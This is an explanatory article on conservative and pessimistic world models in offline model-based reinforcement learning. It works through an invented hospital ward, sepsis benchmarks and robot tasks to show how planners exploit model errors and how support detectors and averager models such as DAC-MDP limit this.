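# Conservative world models and pessimism in model-based reinforcement learning for safety-critical domains

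## Planning from a fixed record, and why the planner finds the model's mistakes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each choice affects the situation in which the next is made. A program usually learns by trial and error, which is a bad way to learn to treat sepsis or drive a lorry. Developers in these domains therefore use existing records, such as hospital charts, driving logs and data from a robot's old controller. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that clinicians hesitate to let even a fully trained program treat a patient, and that using a partly trained one is unacceptable.

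Model-based methods fit a predictive model to the record and then use it to search for good decisions. The model is wrong mostly where the record has little data, and the search tends to end there because an action that few people tried can look far better than it is. Conservative and pessimistic methods try to prevent this by keeping the search close to the recorded data or by penalizing decisions whose outcomes the record leaves uncertain.

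### The basic terms

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as a patient's vital signs and test results. An *action* is something the decision-maker can do in that state, and a *reward* is a numerical score for what follows. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, determines how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so γ = 1 means no discounting.

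The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward to expect from that state onward. The *Bellman equation* splits this total into the next step and everything after it. For the best possible policy it reads, in the form that Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. The "max" causes most of the problems described below.

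*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed record of past decisions, with no new trials. The *behaviour policy* is whoever or whatever made those decisions. A *world model*, or dynamics model, is a learned function that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. Some world models use a compressed representation of the state (*RENEW*, 2026), and some don't predict the reward. A *rollout* is a sequence of steps simulated with the model, and a *planner* is any procedure that computes a policy from the model.

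### A ward with two states

An invented hospital ward is small enough to work through by hand. Recovery pays 1, death pays 0, and there is no discounting, so the value of a state is simply the probability of survival. Patients are either Stable or Deteriorating. The record holds the following:

| State | Treatment | Times given | What happened | Raw frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | a | 100 | 80 recovered, 20 moved to Deteriorating | 0.80 recover at once |
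| Deteriorating | a | 50 | 25 recovered, 25 died | 0.50 recover |
| Deteriorating | b | 40 | 24 recovered, 16 died | 0.60 recover |
| Deteriorating | c | 2 | 2 recovered | 1.00 recover |

(More patients appear in Deteriorating than arrived there from Stable, because some were already in that condition on admission.)

The simplest world model uses the recorded frequencies as probabilities, as does maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method. In Deteriorating, the best of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 is 1.0, so the planner picks c. In Stable, the only treatment gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.0, so the model predicts that every patient on the ward will survive.

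Treatment b, whose estimate is based on 40 patients, gives a survival probability of 0.6 from Deteriorating and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 from Stable. The doctors used a mixture of treatments and saved 51 of 92 deteriorating patients, which gives about 0.91 from Stable. Treatment b therefore offers a small, believable improvement, but the planner instead chooses a treatment with an implausibly good predicted outcome.

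The record cannot show whether c is really that effective or was just lucky. A treatment that saves only three patients in ten will still save both of the first two 9% of the time. If that happened here, the planner's policy yields 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 from Stable, which is worse than both b and the doctors. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* that limited data cannot single out one dynamics model.

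### Why the maximum lands on the errors

Bad luck with c is only part of the explanation, because picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours the ones that err upward, even when each estimate is right on average. Murphy states this as an inequality, E[max Xₐ] ≥ max E[Xₐ], which means the expected value of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest expected value of any single estimate. Statisticians call this effect the optimizer's curse.

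Suppose all three treatments in Deteriorating truly save 60% of patients, and that the estimates for a and b are exact. If c has been tried on two patients, its estimate is 1.0 with probability 0.36, 0.5 with probability 0.48 and 0 with probability 0.16. These average to the true rate of 0.6, but the planner uses c's estimate only when it is higher than 0.6. The average of the highest estimate is therefore 0.36 × 1.0 + 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.744, which is too high by 0.144 even though each estimate is unbiased. More options increase the error. With five such treatments, each tried on two patients, there is an 89% chance that at least one has an estimate of 1.0.

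Overestimates and underestimates also have different effects. An underestimate can hide a good treatment, but it does not make the planner's prediction too high. If both patients given c had died, the planner would have ignored c and predicted 0.6 for Deteriorating, which is correct for b.

Ordinary checks of a model's accuracy may miss this problem because of *distribution shift*. The model learns from situations that the behaviour policy produced, but then has to predict what happens in those that a new policy would produce. Only about 2% of the deteriorating patients in the record received c, so a model that is badly wrong about c can still predict held-out records well. The planner's policy, however, gives c to every deteriorating patient. Using the model only for familiar decisions would not solve the problem. Levine and colleagues observe that offline learning inherently consists of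 "what if" questions, since a policy that beats the recorded behaviour has to differ from it somewhere.

A program that could try treatments on the ward would soon correct this error. If c truly saves three in ten, then after ten more patients its record would be about 5 out of 12, or 0.42, and the planner would switch to b. Several of those patients would have died because of the experiment, which is why nobody wants to run the trial this way. An offline planner gets no new outcomes, so its estimate for c stays at 1.0.

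The error also spreads. The model's figures for Stable may be accurate, yet the value of Stable comes out at 1.0 because the Bellman equation copies the error back from Deteriorating. Updating one value estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*, and methods that learn values without a world model depend on it heavily. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment with one such method, soft actor-critic, on a fixed record from a simulated running robot. The robot's actual performance first improved with training and then collapsed. A larger record did not generally prevent the collapse, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause, since more data should reduce it.

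### Model exploitation

*Model exploitation* occurs when a planner chooses actions because the model overestimates their value. Maximising predicted value is enough to cause this, although the word "exploitation" suggests intent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reports that the term became common only after 2018, and that older work used "model bias" and "compounding error".

The same paper formally defines two transition models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that policy π has a strictly higher value than π′ under the first model and a strictly lower value under the second. On the ward, the fitted model and the true one meet this definition with c at 0.3. From Stable, "give c" has a value of 1.0 under the fitted model and 0.86 under the true one, while "give b" has a value of 0.92 under both.

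The main theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that allows small adjustments to the action probabilities in every direction. If two models rank the policies in such a set differently, and neither rates them all equal, they rank some pair in opposite orders. Restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid this conflict.

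Hospitals should worry less than the theorem's wording suggests. If c truly saves nine in ten patients, the fitted model is only slightly too optimistic, and the policy it ranks highest is the best one. There is still a reversal, because a policy that gives c to 22% of deteriorating patients and a to the rest scores 0.61 under the fitted model, just above b's 0.60, while its true value is 0.588, just below. This counts as exploitation under the definition but harms nobody, since no planner would choose either policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concedes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. The risk depends on the size of the model's error for the policy the planner picks.

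The evidence is mixed on how badly planning in a learned model fails without safeguards. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier proof by Ross and Bagnell that, in the worst case, fitting a model to a fixed record and planning in it without safeguards can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Levine and colleagues cite a test in which an unmodified model-based method designed for online use did reasonably well on standard offline tasks, while a comparable model-free method learned nothing useful. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on one simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum. It attributes this to a planner that looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step, so each new observation can correct the last prediction. Replanning does not offer the same protection when a treatment decision cannot be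 reversed.

### How one-step errors add up

The *simulation lemma* bounds the error in a model's value estimates when its one-step predictions are slightly off. Small one-step errors add up over the horizon, the number of steps the plan looks ahead. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002 in work on exploration, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the tightest version.

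Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the plan runs for H steps, and δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states at any step. If the rewards are known, the classical bound on the error in a policy's value is δH(H − 1)/2. This bound grows roughly with the square of H because an early error in predicting the state affects the predicted reward of every later step. An error in the reward affects only its own step, so reward errors add up in proportion to H. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore treats reward error as the lesser problem.

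Lobel and Parr noticed that the classical proof counts too much. It lets the model misplace a fresh share of the whole probability at each step, including the part that has already gone astray, until the total exceeds everything there is to misplace. Their bound tracks the part still on course, which shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ per step, and gives H − (1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ)/δ. With δ at 1%, the results are:

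| Steps | Largest possible total reward | Classical bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

Even under the better bound, a model that is 99% right at every step can misjudge the value of a hundred-step plan by more than a third of the total possible reward. Lobel and Parr construct a case in which the error equals their bound.

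The lemma compares one policy in two worlds, but a planner also chooses the policy. Lobel and Parr show that this choice at most doubles the error. The loss from planning in the wrong model is no more than the model's error for the truly best policy plus its error for the policy the planner chooses. On the ward, with c at 0.3 and the other figures exact, those errors are 0 and 0.14, and the actual loss is 0.92 − 0.86 = 0.06.

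*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the lemma in reverse to calculate how far ahead one may safely plan. It measures this distance by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for a discount factor γ of 0.9. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability and the designer will tolerate contradictions in ranking worth up to one step's full reward, the longest safe effective horizon is 11 steps. Many applications use a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps.

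These bounds assume that the model's worst error occurs everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma with the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. This form fits the ward better. The model's error about c is 0.7, and a patient who starts Stable reaches c with probability 0.2. The product, 0.14, is exactly the gap between the predicted 1.0 and the actual 0.86. Under a policy that gives b, the error about c has no weight. A model can therefore be badly wrong and still be safe to plan with, provided the plan avoids the part that is wrong.

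### Conservatism and pessimism

There are two ways to keep the planner away from the model's mistakes. *Conservatism* means keeping the model or the policy close to what the record contains. *Pessimism* means giving a low value to whatever the record leaves uncertain. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of data rather than from chance in the world. The effect of treatment c is uncertain in this way because the record has too little data on it. Whether the next patient on treatment b survives is a matter of chance, which the record describes fairly well.

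Conservatism and pessimism can lead to different treatments. A very conservative policy would copy the doctors' most common choice in Deteriorating, which is a, and save half the patients, without having to estimate the value of c. A pessimistic planner might value c at 0, then compare a and b by their estimated values and choose b, which has a value of 0.6.

Many papers use "conservative" and "pessimistic" interchangeably. Levine and colleagues write of "a conservative or pessimistic value function". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* lists MOReL among conservative methods, although Kidambi and colleagues call their construction pessimistic. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) claims "controllable conservatism" for a method that trains its model to predict next states with nearly the lowest value in a set of plausible ones, which is pessimism in the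 sense above.

Either kind of caution has a downside. Lin and colleagues argue that existing robust methods are excessively pessimistic and generalise poorly as a result. In the ward example, if c truly saves nine patients in ten, refusing it lowers the probability of survival from the Stable state from 0.98 to 0.92. If c saves only three in ten, trusting it lowers survival by the same 0.06. A hospital cannot tell from two patients which loss it faces.

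## Deciding where the record supports the model

A cautious planner first needs a *detector* to identify which of the model's predictions to trust. The detector marks a state-action pair as *supported* if the record covers it well enough to trust the model there, and as unsupported otherwise. What the model should predict after an unsupported action is a separate choice.

### The ideal detector

Kidambi and colleagues define the detector that a designer would like to have. It classes a pair (s, a) as known only if the designer can guarantee that

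TV( P̂(· | s, a), P(· | s, a) ) ≤ α

Here P̂ is the model, P is the real world, and TV is the *total variation distance*, the share of probability that the model misplaces, as in the simulation lemma. For a deteriorating patient on the ward, this is the gap between the estimated and the true chance of recovery. Treatment c stays unknown even if the model happens to be exactly right about it, because nothing guarantees that it is.

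Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. With n patients, the error is at most √(1.84/n) at 95% confidence. For deteriorating patients, this bound is 0.19 for treatment a, 0.21 for b and 0.96 for c. A designer who wanted α = 0.05 would need 738 patients for each treatment in each state, far more than the ward has for any combination.

Real problems are harder because a patient can move to any of hundreds of states. For problems with finitely many states, Kidambi and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. Their formula also contains the smallest non-zero transition probability in the real world, which nobody knows. For neural networks, they use a heuristic instead.

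*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) tested the rigorous approach on a sepsis simulator whose true dynamics were known, computing 95% confidence sets from 2,000 to 10,000 simulated hospital stays. The sets were valid, but the range they allowed for a policy's value covered 94% of the distance between the worst and best possible outcomes, so they could not show that any policy was better than any other. Practical detectors therefore give up the statistical guarantee and instead compare a quantity that tends to correlate with model error against a threshold.

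### Visit counts

The simplest measure of support is N(s, a), the number of times the pair occurs in the record. The pair is supported if N(s, a) ≥ τ. On the ward, τ = 20 excludes treatment c and keeps a and b. Lowering τ to 1 keeps c too, which brings back the prediction that everybody survives. Raising it to 45 excludes both b and c, leaving a as the only option for a deteriorating patient.

A higher threshold makes the remaining estimates more reliable but leaves the planner fewer options. Reliability also improves slowly. For a treatment that saves about 60% of patients, increasing the number of patients from 5 to 20 only halves the standard error of the estimate, from 0.22 to 0.11.

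Sepsis researchers have used both of these numbers. The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues trained in 2018 on intensive-care records to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, had a threshold of 5. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, raised it to 20 when they turned the same kind of model into a public benchmark. (Their text requires at least 20 occurrences, their formula more than 20.) They also built a version with the old threshold for comparison:

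| | Actual record | Best policy, threshold 5 | Best policy, threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Average number of four-hour steps | 13.3 | 24.8 | 11.0 |

It is hard to believe that better dosing would save 96% of these patients. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the policy exploits rare actions that turned out well by chance. To check, they disabled supported actions at random and evaluated the policies again, repeating this 32 times. The results varied more with a threshold of 5, as expected if that version's best policy depends on a few lucky entries. The figure of 0.88 may still be partly due to luck.

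According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), Jeter and colleagues had raised this worry about the AI Clinician itself. They warned that the method might recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients, because the usual treatments have consistently poor results in that group while rarer ones may have high but noisy values. The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that rare or unseen transitions were not available to the program, and that over two-thirds of its suggestions were actions that doctors took at least 5% of the time. That leaves up to a third that doctors took less often, and the 0.96 in the table suggests that five occurrences are weak protection.

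Alif and colleagues varied the threshold on their 606-state simulator. Their test checks whether a claim that one policy beats another is robust to the missing data. The last column below gives the share of claims that passed this test but were false in the simulator.

| Hospital stays | Threshold | States kept | Supported actions per state | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 184 | 1.27 | 23.2% |
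| 2,000 | 20 | 87 | 1.00 | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 290 | 1.68 | 7.9% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 192 | 1.25 | 7.5% |

With 2,000 stays, the higher threshold removes most of the false claims, but it leaves only one action per state, so the planner has no alternatives to compare. With 10,000 stays, it removes a third of the states and hardly reduces the errors. The simulated doctors chose the best treatment 95% of the time, so every alternative is rare in the record, which would be more useful if the doctors had disagreed more.

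Counts also don't measure how bad the unseen outcomes might be. A treatment that kills one patient in 20 has a 36% chance of causing no deaths among its first 20 patients. Counting also treats each state-action pair as unrelated to the others. Blood pressures and joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so on raw measurements nearly every count would be 0 or 1.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

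For continuous data, a detector can measure how far a pair lies from its k nearest neighbours in the record:

d(s, a) = (1/k) · Σ ‖(s, a) − (sᵢ, aᵢ)‖

The pair is supported if this average distance is below a threshold. The method needs no training, and it flags patients unlike anyone in the record. The choice of k works much like a minimum count. With k = 2, treatment c has two exact matches and a distance of 0, so it passes. With k = 20, the other eighteen neighbours have to be patients who received a different treatment, which increases the distance.

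The difficulty is deciding which differences matter. One heart-pump task, described below, has 73 inputs, 72 describing the patient and one giving the pump setting. A patient with ordinary readings can look close to the record even if no doctor would have used the proposed setting. Giving the pump setting more weight helps, but somebody has to choose the weight. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) note in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that grouping patients by distance works poorly with many features, and that similarity in some features matters more than in others.

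Distance is also a good proxy for error only if similar state-action pairs have similar outcomes. When a robot's foot is one millimetre above the floor, its position is very close to that of a foot touching the floor, but the forces on the leg are quite different.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Kidambi and colleagues use a different heuristic. They train four neural networks on the same record, with different starting weights and a different order of training examples, and measure the largest gap between any two predictions of the next state:

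disc(s, a) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

Training pulls the networks' predictions together where the record has plenty of data. Elsewhere, the predictions tend to diverge because nothing pushes them to agree. A state-action pair counts as unsupported if the gap between predictions is above the threshold. This test doesn't require a measure of distance between patients. The networks may also agree about a pair that never occurred, which lets the planner go somewhat beyond the record.

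But models can agree and still be wrong. On the ward, every model fitted to the raw frequencies will predict that c saves everyone. Varying the data hardly helps. Suppose the hospital creates new records by drawing 92 deteriorating patients at random from the original 92, with repeats allowed. (This is the statistical bootstrap, which is unrelated to the bootstrapping of value estimates.) About 13% of these records contain nobody who received c, and in the rest its survival rate is exactly 1.0. The estimates for b vary with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so judging by spread would make c look like the best-established treatment on the ward.

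Liu and colleagues refitted their sepsis model to 100 resampled versions of the data and used the spread in the results to decide which treatments were clearly inferior. They warn that this method cannot detect biases or coincidences in the original data. Comparing neural networks trained from different starting weights has the same limitation when the networks all fit the same cases that turned out well by chance.

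Choosing the threshold is also difficult. The gap is a distance between predicted states, so no threshold on it corresponds to a given α. Kidambi and colleagues chose their thresholds with the help of rollouts in the real environment, which for them was a simulated robot, but a hospital cannot run such rollouts. Conformal calibration sets thresholds from errors on held-out data, and its basic form gives a guarantee only for cases that resemble the record.

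### Learned densities

A density model estimates how common a given combination of values is in the data. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, build a detector of this kind, called GORMPO. It scores each step of a rollout by

û = tanh( max( τ − log p(s′, a), 0 ) )

where s′ is the next state that the world model predicts and p is the learned density. The score is 0 where the density is above the threshold and rises towards 1 as the density falls. GORMPO subtracts a multiple of it from the predicted reward, so unsupported steps remain possible but cost something. The authors set τ so that 1% of held-out recorded data falls below it.

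Scoring the predicted next state catches rollouts that drift into situations nobody recorded. But the score ignores the current state, and Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that it measures coverage, not the model's accuracy. Suppose the doctors had given treatment a only to stable patients, and the model wrongly predicted that it would also cure deteriorating ones. "Treatment a, then recovery" would still be common in the record because of the 80 stable patients who recovered, so the detector would pass a treatment that nobody had tried on deteriorating patients.

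The paper proves that a policy's real value is at least its penalised value in the model, minus the errors of the density, reward and world models multiplied by the effective horizon. The proof assumes that the density model's error is bounded at every point, which the paper concedes nobody can verify.

One study compared five density models: a kernel estimate based on the 100 nearest recorded points, a variational autoencoder (VAE), a diffusion model, and two normalizing flows (RealNVP and NeuralODE). To test detection, it added random noise to recorded data and checked whether each model could tell the altered data from the originals. It then trained policies with each detector.

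The clinical record covers 379 patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts pump too little blood and who depend on a mechanical pump. The task is to turn the pump down without destabilising the patient. NeuralODE was the best detector here, and of the five models its policy also kept patients most stable and changed the pump setting least abruptly. RealNVP did best at weaning patients off the pump. The VAE and the diffusion model gave no penalty during training, and their policies kept patients less stable. All these results come from a learned simulator of patients.

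The other tests used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, with 22% to 27.5% of the data removed from one region to create gaps. Tumay and colleagues added their detectors to two existing planners: MBPO, which has no safeguard against model errors, and MOBILE, which already penalises disagreement between world models. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert.

| Simulated robot | Best detector | MBPO alone | MBPO with best detector | MOBILE alone | MOBILE with best detector | Top score with MOBILE |
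|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | VAE | 63.7 | 89.9 | 104.0 | 106.0 | 106.0 (VAE) |
| Hopper | RealNVP | 4.8 | 10.0 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 113.0 (VAE, diffusion) |
| Walker | RealNVP | 3.2 | 10.1 | 116.0 | 118.0 | 118.0 (RealNVP) |

Tumay and colleagues conclude that better detection generally leads to better policies when the dynamics are stable, but that a more pessimistic detector can be preferable when the dynamics are uncertain. Half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, whereas hopper and walker episodes end at unpredictable times. On the hopper, the diffusion model was the worst at recognising shifted data but still tied for the top score. Tumay and colleagues suggest that its penalty was close to the maximum almost everywhere. Such a penalty doesn't detect shifted data, but it probably helps by making simulated steps worth less than recorded ones, which keeps the policy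 near the record.

This evidence is weak because each score averages three training runs, and MOBILE's 95.2 on the hopper has a standard deviation of 24.5, larger than the 17.8-point gain to 113.0. The walker's dynamics are also uncertain, but the best detector still scored highest there, by one point, so only the hopper supports the exception for uncertain dynamics.

The kernel estimate's result is more useful to a designer. On the hopper and the walker, the estimate ranked shifted data well below genuine data, but its yes-or-no decisions were little better than guessing because the threshold was in the wrong place. A detector needs both a good measure and a good threshold, and the record contains few clear examples of unsupported pairs for setting the threshold.

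### Errors that more data will not reveal

All four kinds of detector detect a lack of data, so they miss errors where data is plentiful but the state description leaves out something important.

Suppose a record assigns the same state to 1,000 mildly ill and 1,000 severely ill patients, and a drug raises survival from 0.8 to 0.9 in the mild group and from 0.3 to 0.4 in the severe group. Doctors give it to 100 of the mild patients and 900 of the severe ones. Of the 1,000 patients who receive the drug, 450 survive, compared with 750 of the 1,000 who do not. A model that cannot distinguish the two groups will predict that the drug lowers survival from 0.75 to 0.45, although it helps both. Support checks would not reveal this error, because each option has 1,000 patients, well above a count threshold of 20, resampling hardly changes the estimates, and both options lie in the densest part of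 the record.

Liu and colleagues found this bias in sepsis models that group patients into clusters. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, so a cluster that mixes them with healthier patients leads the planner to treat too little. Liu and colleagues reduced this mixing, but did not eliminate it, by basing the clusters on the combinations of features most closely related to treatment and outcome. An unusual patient still goes into the nearest cluster, however poor the match, and a count-based detector then treats all the cluster's data as evidence about that patient.

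Better clusters cannot help when the missing factor is not in the record. A *hidden confounder* is a missing factor that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, such as a doctor's impression at the bedside. Alif and colleagues created one by removing diabetes from the recorded state of their simulator, although the simulated doctors could still see it. With 10,000 stays and a threshold of 20, the share of false claims rose from 7.5% to 43.7%. When they also removed blood glucose, the share was only 9.8%, so removing more information does not always do more damage. A hospital would not know which of these situations it was in, since it has no true simulator to compare with.

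## Allowing only next states that were observed

When a detector flags a state-action pair as unsupported, a *completion rule* determines what the model predicts there. One family of rules allows only next states that appear somewhere in the record. A model that follows such a rule can combine recorded outcomes in new proportions, but it can't predict an outcome that is absent from the record.

### Averagers

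The idea comes from work on a different problem, estimating values when there are too many states to store one for each. A program can store values for a sample of states and estimate the rest, but repeated Bellman updates may then diverge because some ways of estimating magnify errors. Suppose a program stores the chance of survival at severities 0.4 and 0.5, and estimates it at 1.0 by extending a straight line through those two points. An error of 0.1 in the stored value at 0.5 changes the estimate at 1.0 by 0.6, and the next round of updates may copy that larger error into other states.

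An *averager* estimates a state's value as a weighted average of stored values, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The k-nearest-neighbour method, for example, gives the k closest sample states a weight of 1/k each. *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (Gordon, 1995) proved that a wide class of methods using such estimators converges. *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning*, also by Gordon, restates the condition that the estimator must not enlarge differences: if no stored value changes by more than x, no estimate may change by more than x. A Bellman update shrinks differences by the discount factor γ, so when γ is below 1, the two steps together shrink them every round and the values settle on a single answer. *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning in Average-Cost Problems* (Ormoneit and Glynn, 2002) later used "local averaging", also to keep value estimates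 stable.

Gordon also noticed that planning approximately with an averager in one environment is the same as planning exactly in another, where every action leads to a sample state. Suppose an action leads to state s′, and the averager values s′ at 0.7 times the value of sample state x plus 0.3 times that of y. The result is the same as if the action had led to x with probability 0.7 and to y with probability 0.3.

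Gordon's method takes the true dynamics as given. Jong and Stone (2007), in *Model-Based Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them with a second averager that predicts an action's effect from recorded uses of the same action in similar states. Their simplest version copied the recorded next state, which generalised poorly over large distances. If a robot once turned from a heading of 10° to 15°, this version predicts that a robot at 40° will end up at 15°. Copying the change in state worked better, so that the robot at 40° turns to 45°. The data may not include a heading of 45°, so they replaced each predicted state with a weighted mixture of recorded states nearby.

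### The DeepAveragers model

Shrestha, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAveragers*, adapted averagers to offline learning by charging for distance. Their model, the Deep Averagers with Costs MDP or DAC-MDP, uses a record of N steps, each made up of a state sᵢ, an action aᵢ, a reward rᵢ and a next state sᵢ′. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal description of a world with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.) To predict what follows action a in state s, the model finds the k nearest recorded pairs and computes

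R̃(s, a) = (1/k) · Σ [ rᵢ − C · d(s, a, sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

T̃(s, a, s′) = (1/k) · (number of the k neighbours whose next state was s′)

R̃ is the predicted reward and T̃ the predicted probability of reaching s′. The distance d is the straight-line distance between the two states if the actions are the same, and infinite if they differ. The designer chooses C, the penalty per unit of distance.

Suppose each patient is described by a severity score, and a doctor is considering treatment b for a patient with a score of 0.6. Among past patients who received b, the two with the nearest scores had 0.5 and 0.8. The first recovered and the second died. With k = 2, the model predicts recovery or death with equal probability. The predicted reward is ½(1 − 0.1C) + ½(0 − 0.2C) = 0.5 − 0.15C, or 0.35 if C is 1.

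This model can be solved exactly, even with infinitely many possible states, because every transition ends in one of the recorded next states, which form a *finite core* of at most N states. Each action leads to at most k states, all in the core, so the core's values can be computed without considering any other state. Value iteration computes them by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Shrestha and colleagues' program did this for a million states in under 30 seconds on a graphics processor. To act in a state outside the core, the agent looks up the neighbours for each action, averages their rewards and the discounted values of their next states, subtracts the distance cost, and picks the action with the highest result.

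Straight-line distance between raw images is a poor measure of their similarity, so for image-based tasks the model measures distance between compressed representations from a neural network, which is why the name includes "deep". The model's quality therefore depends on which images have similar representations.

Keeping to recorded states avoids an error that ordinary regression makes. A network that minimises squared error predicts the average of the possible next states, which may be impossible. If a robot's foot either grips the floor or slides ten centimetres, the network predicts a five-centimetre slide. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained standard networks on 10,000 examples from a one-dimensional transition function with sudden jumps. Near the jumps, the networks predicted states that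 never occurred in the training examples. A DAC-MDP would instead assign some probability to each recorded outcome.

A DAC-MDP *stitches* its values from fragments of different histories. On the ward, the 0.92 for a stable patient under treatment b combines the first step of 100 stable patients with the outcomes of 40 deteriorating ones. This value would be the same even if none of the 20 patients who went from Stable to Deteriorating had ever received b. Stitching lets a planner find a better course of treatment than any patient in the record received, but it assumes that patients who reach a state by different routes will respond alike. A DAC-MDP also joins states that are only similar, and it penalizes each such join based on the distance between them.

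### The performance guarantee

Shrestha and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the resulting policy performs in the real world. With probability at least 1 − η,

V(policy) ≥ V* − 2 · ( L · d̄max + Qmax · ε ) / (1 − γ), where ε = √( ln(2M/η) / (2k) )

V* is the value of the best possible policy. The amount subtracted from it has four parts:

- **L · d̄max** is the error from relying on neighbours that are not exact matches. d̄max is the largest average distance from any state-action pair to its k neighbours. L limits how fast values can change with distance, when one looks a single step ahead using the true dynamics and then applies the model's values.
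- **Qmax · ε** is the error from chance in the neighbours' outcomes. Qmax is the highest value in the model, and M is the number of different neighbour sets that can arise.
- **1/(1 − γ)** is the effective horizon, over which errors accumulate.
- **The factor 2** covers both overrating the chosen policy and underrating the best one.

A larger k averages out more randomness but includes neighbours that are farther away. In practice the bound is too loose to certify anything. Shrestha and colleagues used k = 5 in most of their experiments. With that k, η = 5% and only 1,000 possible neighbour sets, ε is about 1.03, so the allowance for chance alone exceeds the highest value in the model. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 53,000 neighbours. The bound also gives no guarantee if any action has fewer than k records, because d̄max is then infinite.

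C doesn't appear in the formula, although it affects the model's values and therefore L and Qmax. In the proof, raising C reduces the largest possible overestimate and increases the largest possible underestimate by the same amount, so the two changes cancel as long as C is no greater than L. When C exceeds L, exact matches still receive no penalty, so their possible overestimate stops falling while the underestimates elsewhere keep growing. The term 2L should then be L + C, and the guarantee weakens as C rises. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the penalty helps, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

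### What the cost does to the policy

Shrestha and colleagues tested the cost on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. They built three records of 100,000 transitions each: one from random policies, one from a well-trained policy, and one from a mixture of policies with varying amounts of random behaviour. They varied C from 0 to 1,000,000 and kept k at 1.

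| Record | C = 0 | Moderate C | Very large C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policies | very poor | good | fails |
| Mixture | very poor | good | fails |
| Well-trained policy | very poor | good | good |

When C is 0, the plan can jump between distant parts of the record without penalty. Restricting the model to recorded next states therefore did not protect against this by itself, even on an easy task with plenty of data.

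A very large C has the opposite effect. The state where one recorded step ends is normally where the next begins, so with k = 1, repeating the recorded action incurs no penalty. Any other action requires a jump to a state where that action was recorded, with a penalty of C times the distance. As C grows, the plan comes closer to replaying the record, including its bad decisions. Such conservatism works only if the behaviour policy was good. Between the extremes, performance hardly depended on C. Repeating the test with 10,000 transitions gave the same pattern, although the choice of k mattered more.

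Shrestha and colleagues also tested the planner on eight Atari games, using state representations from two model-free methods, the deep Q-network (DQN) and BCQ, which avoids actions that the behaviour policy rarely took. On records of 100,000 transitions, a single default setting (k = 5, C = 1) did at least as well as the method that supplied the representation in most cases, but much worse than BCQ on *Space Invaders*, *Q\*bert* and *Atlantis*. On 2.5 million transitions, the planner matched or beat that method in every case but one. For these larger tests, the researchers chose the best of six settings by trying them in the real game, and a hospital could not try out settings on patients in this way.

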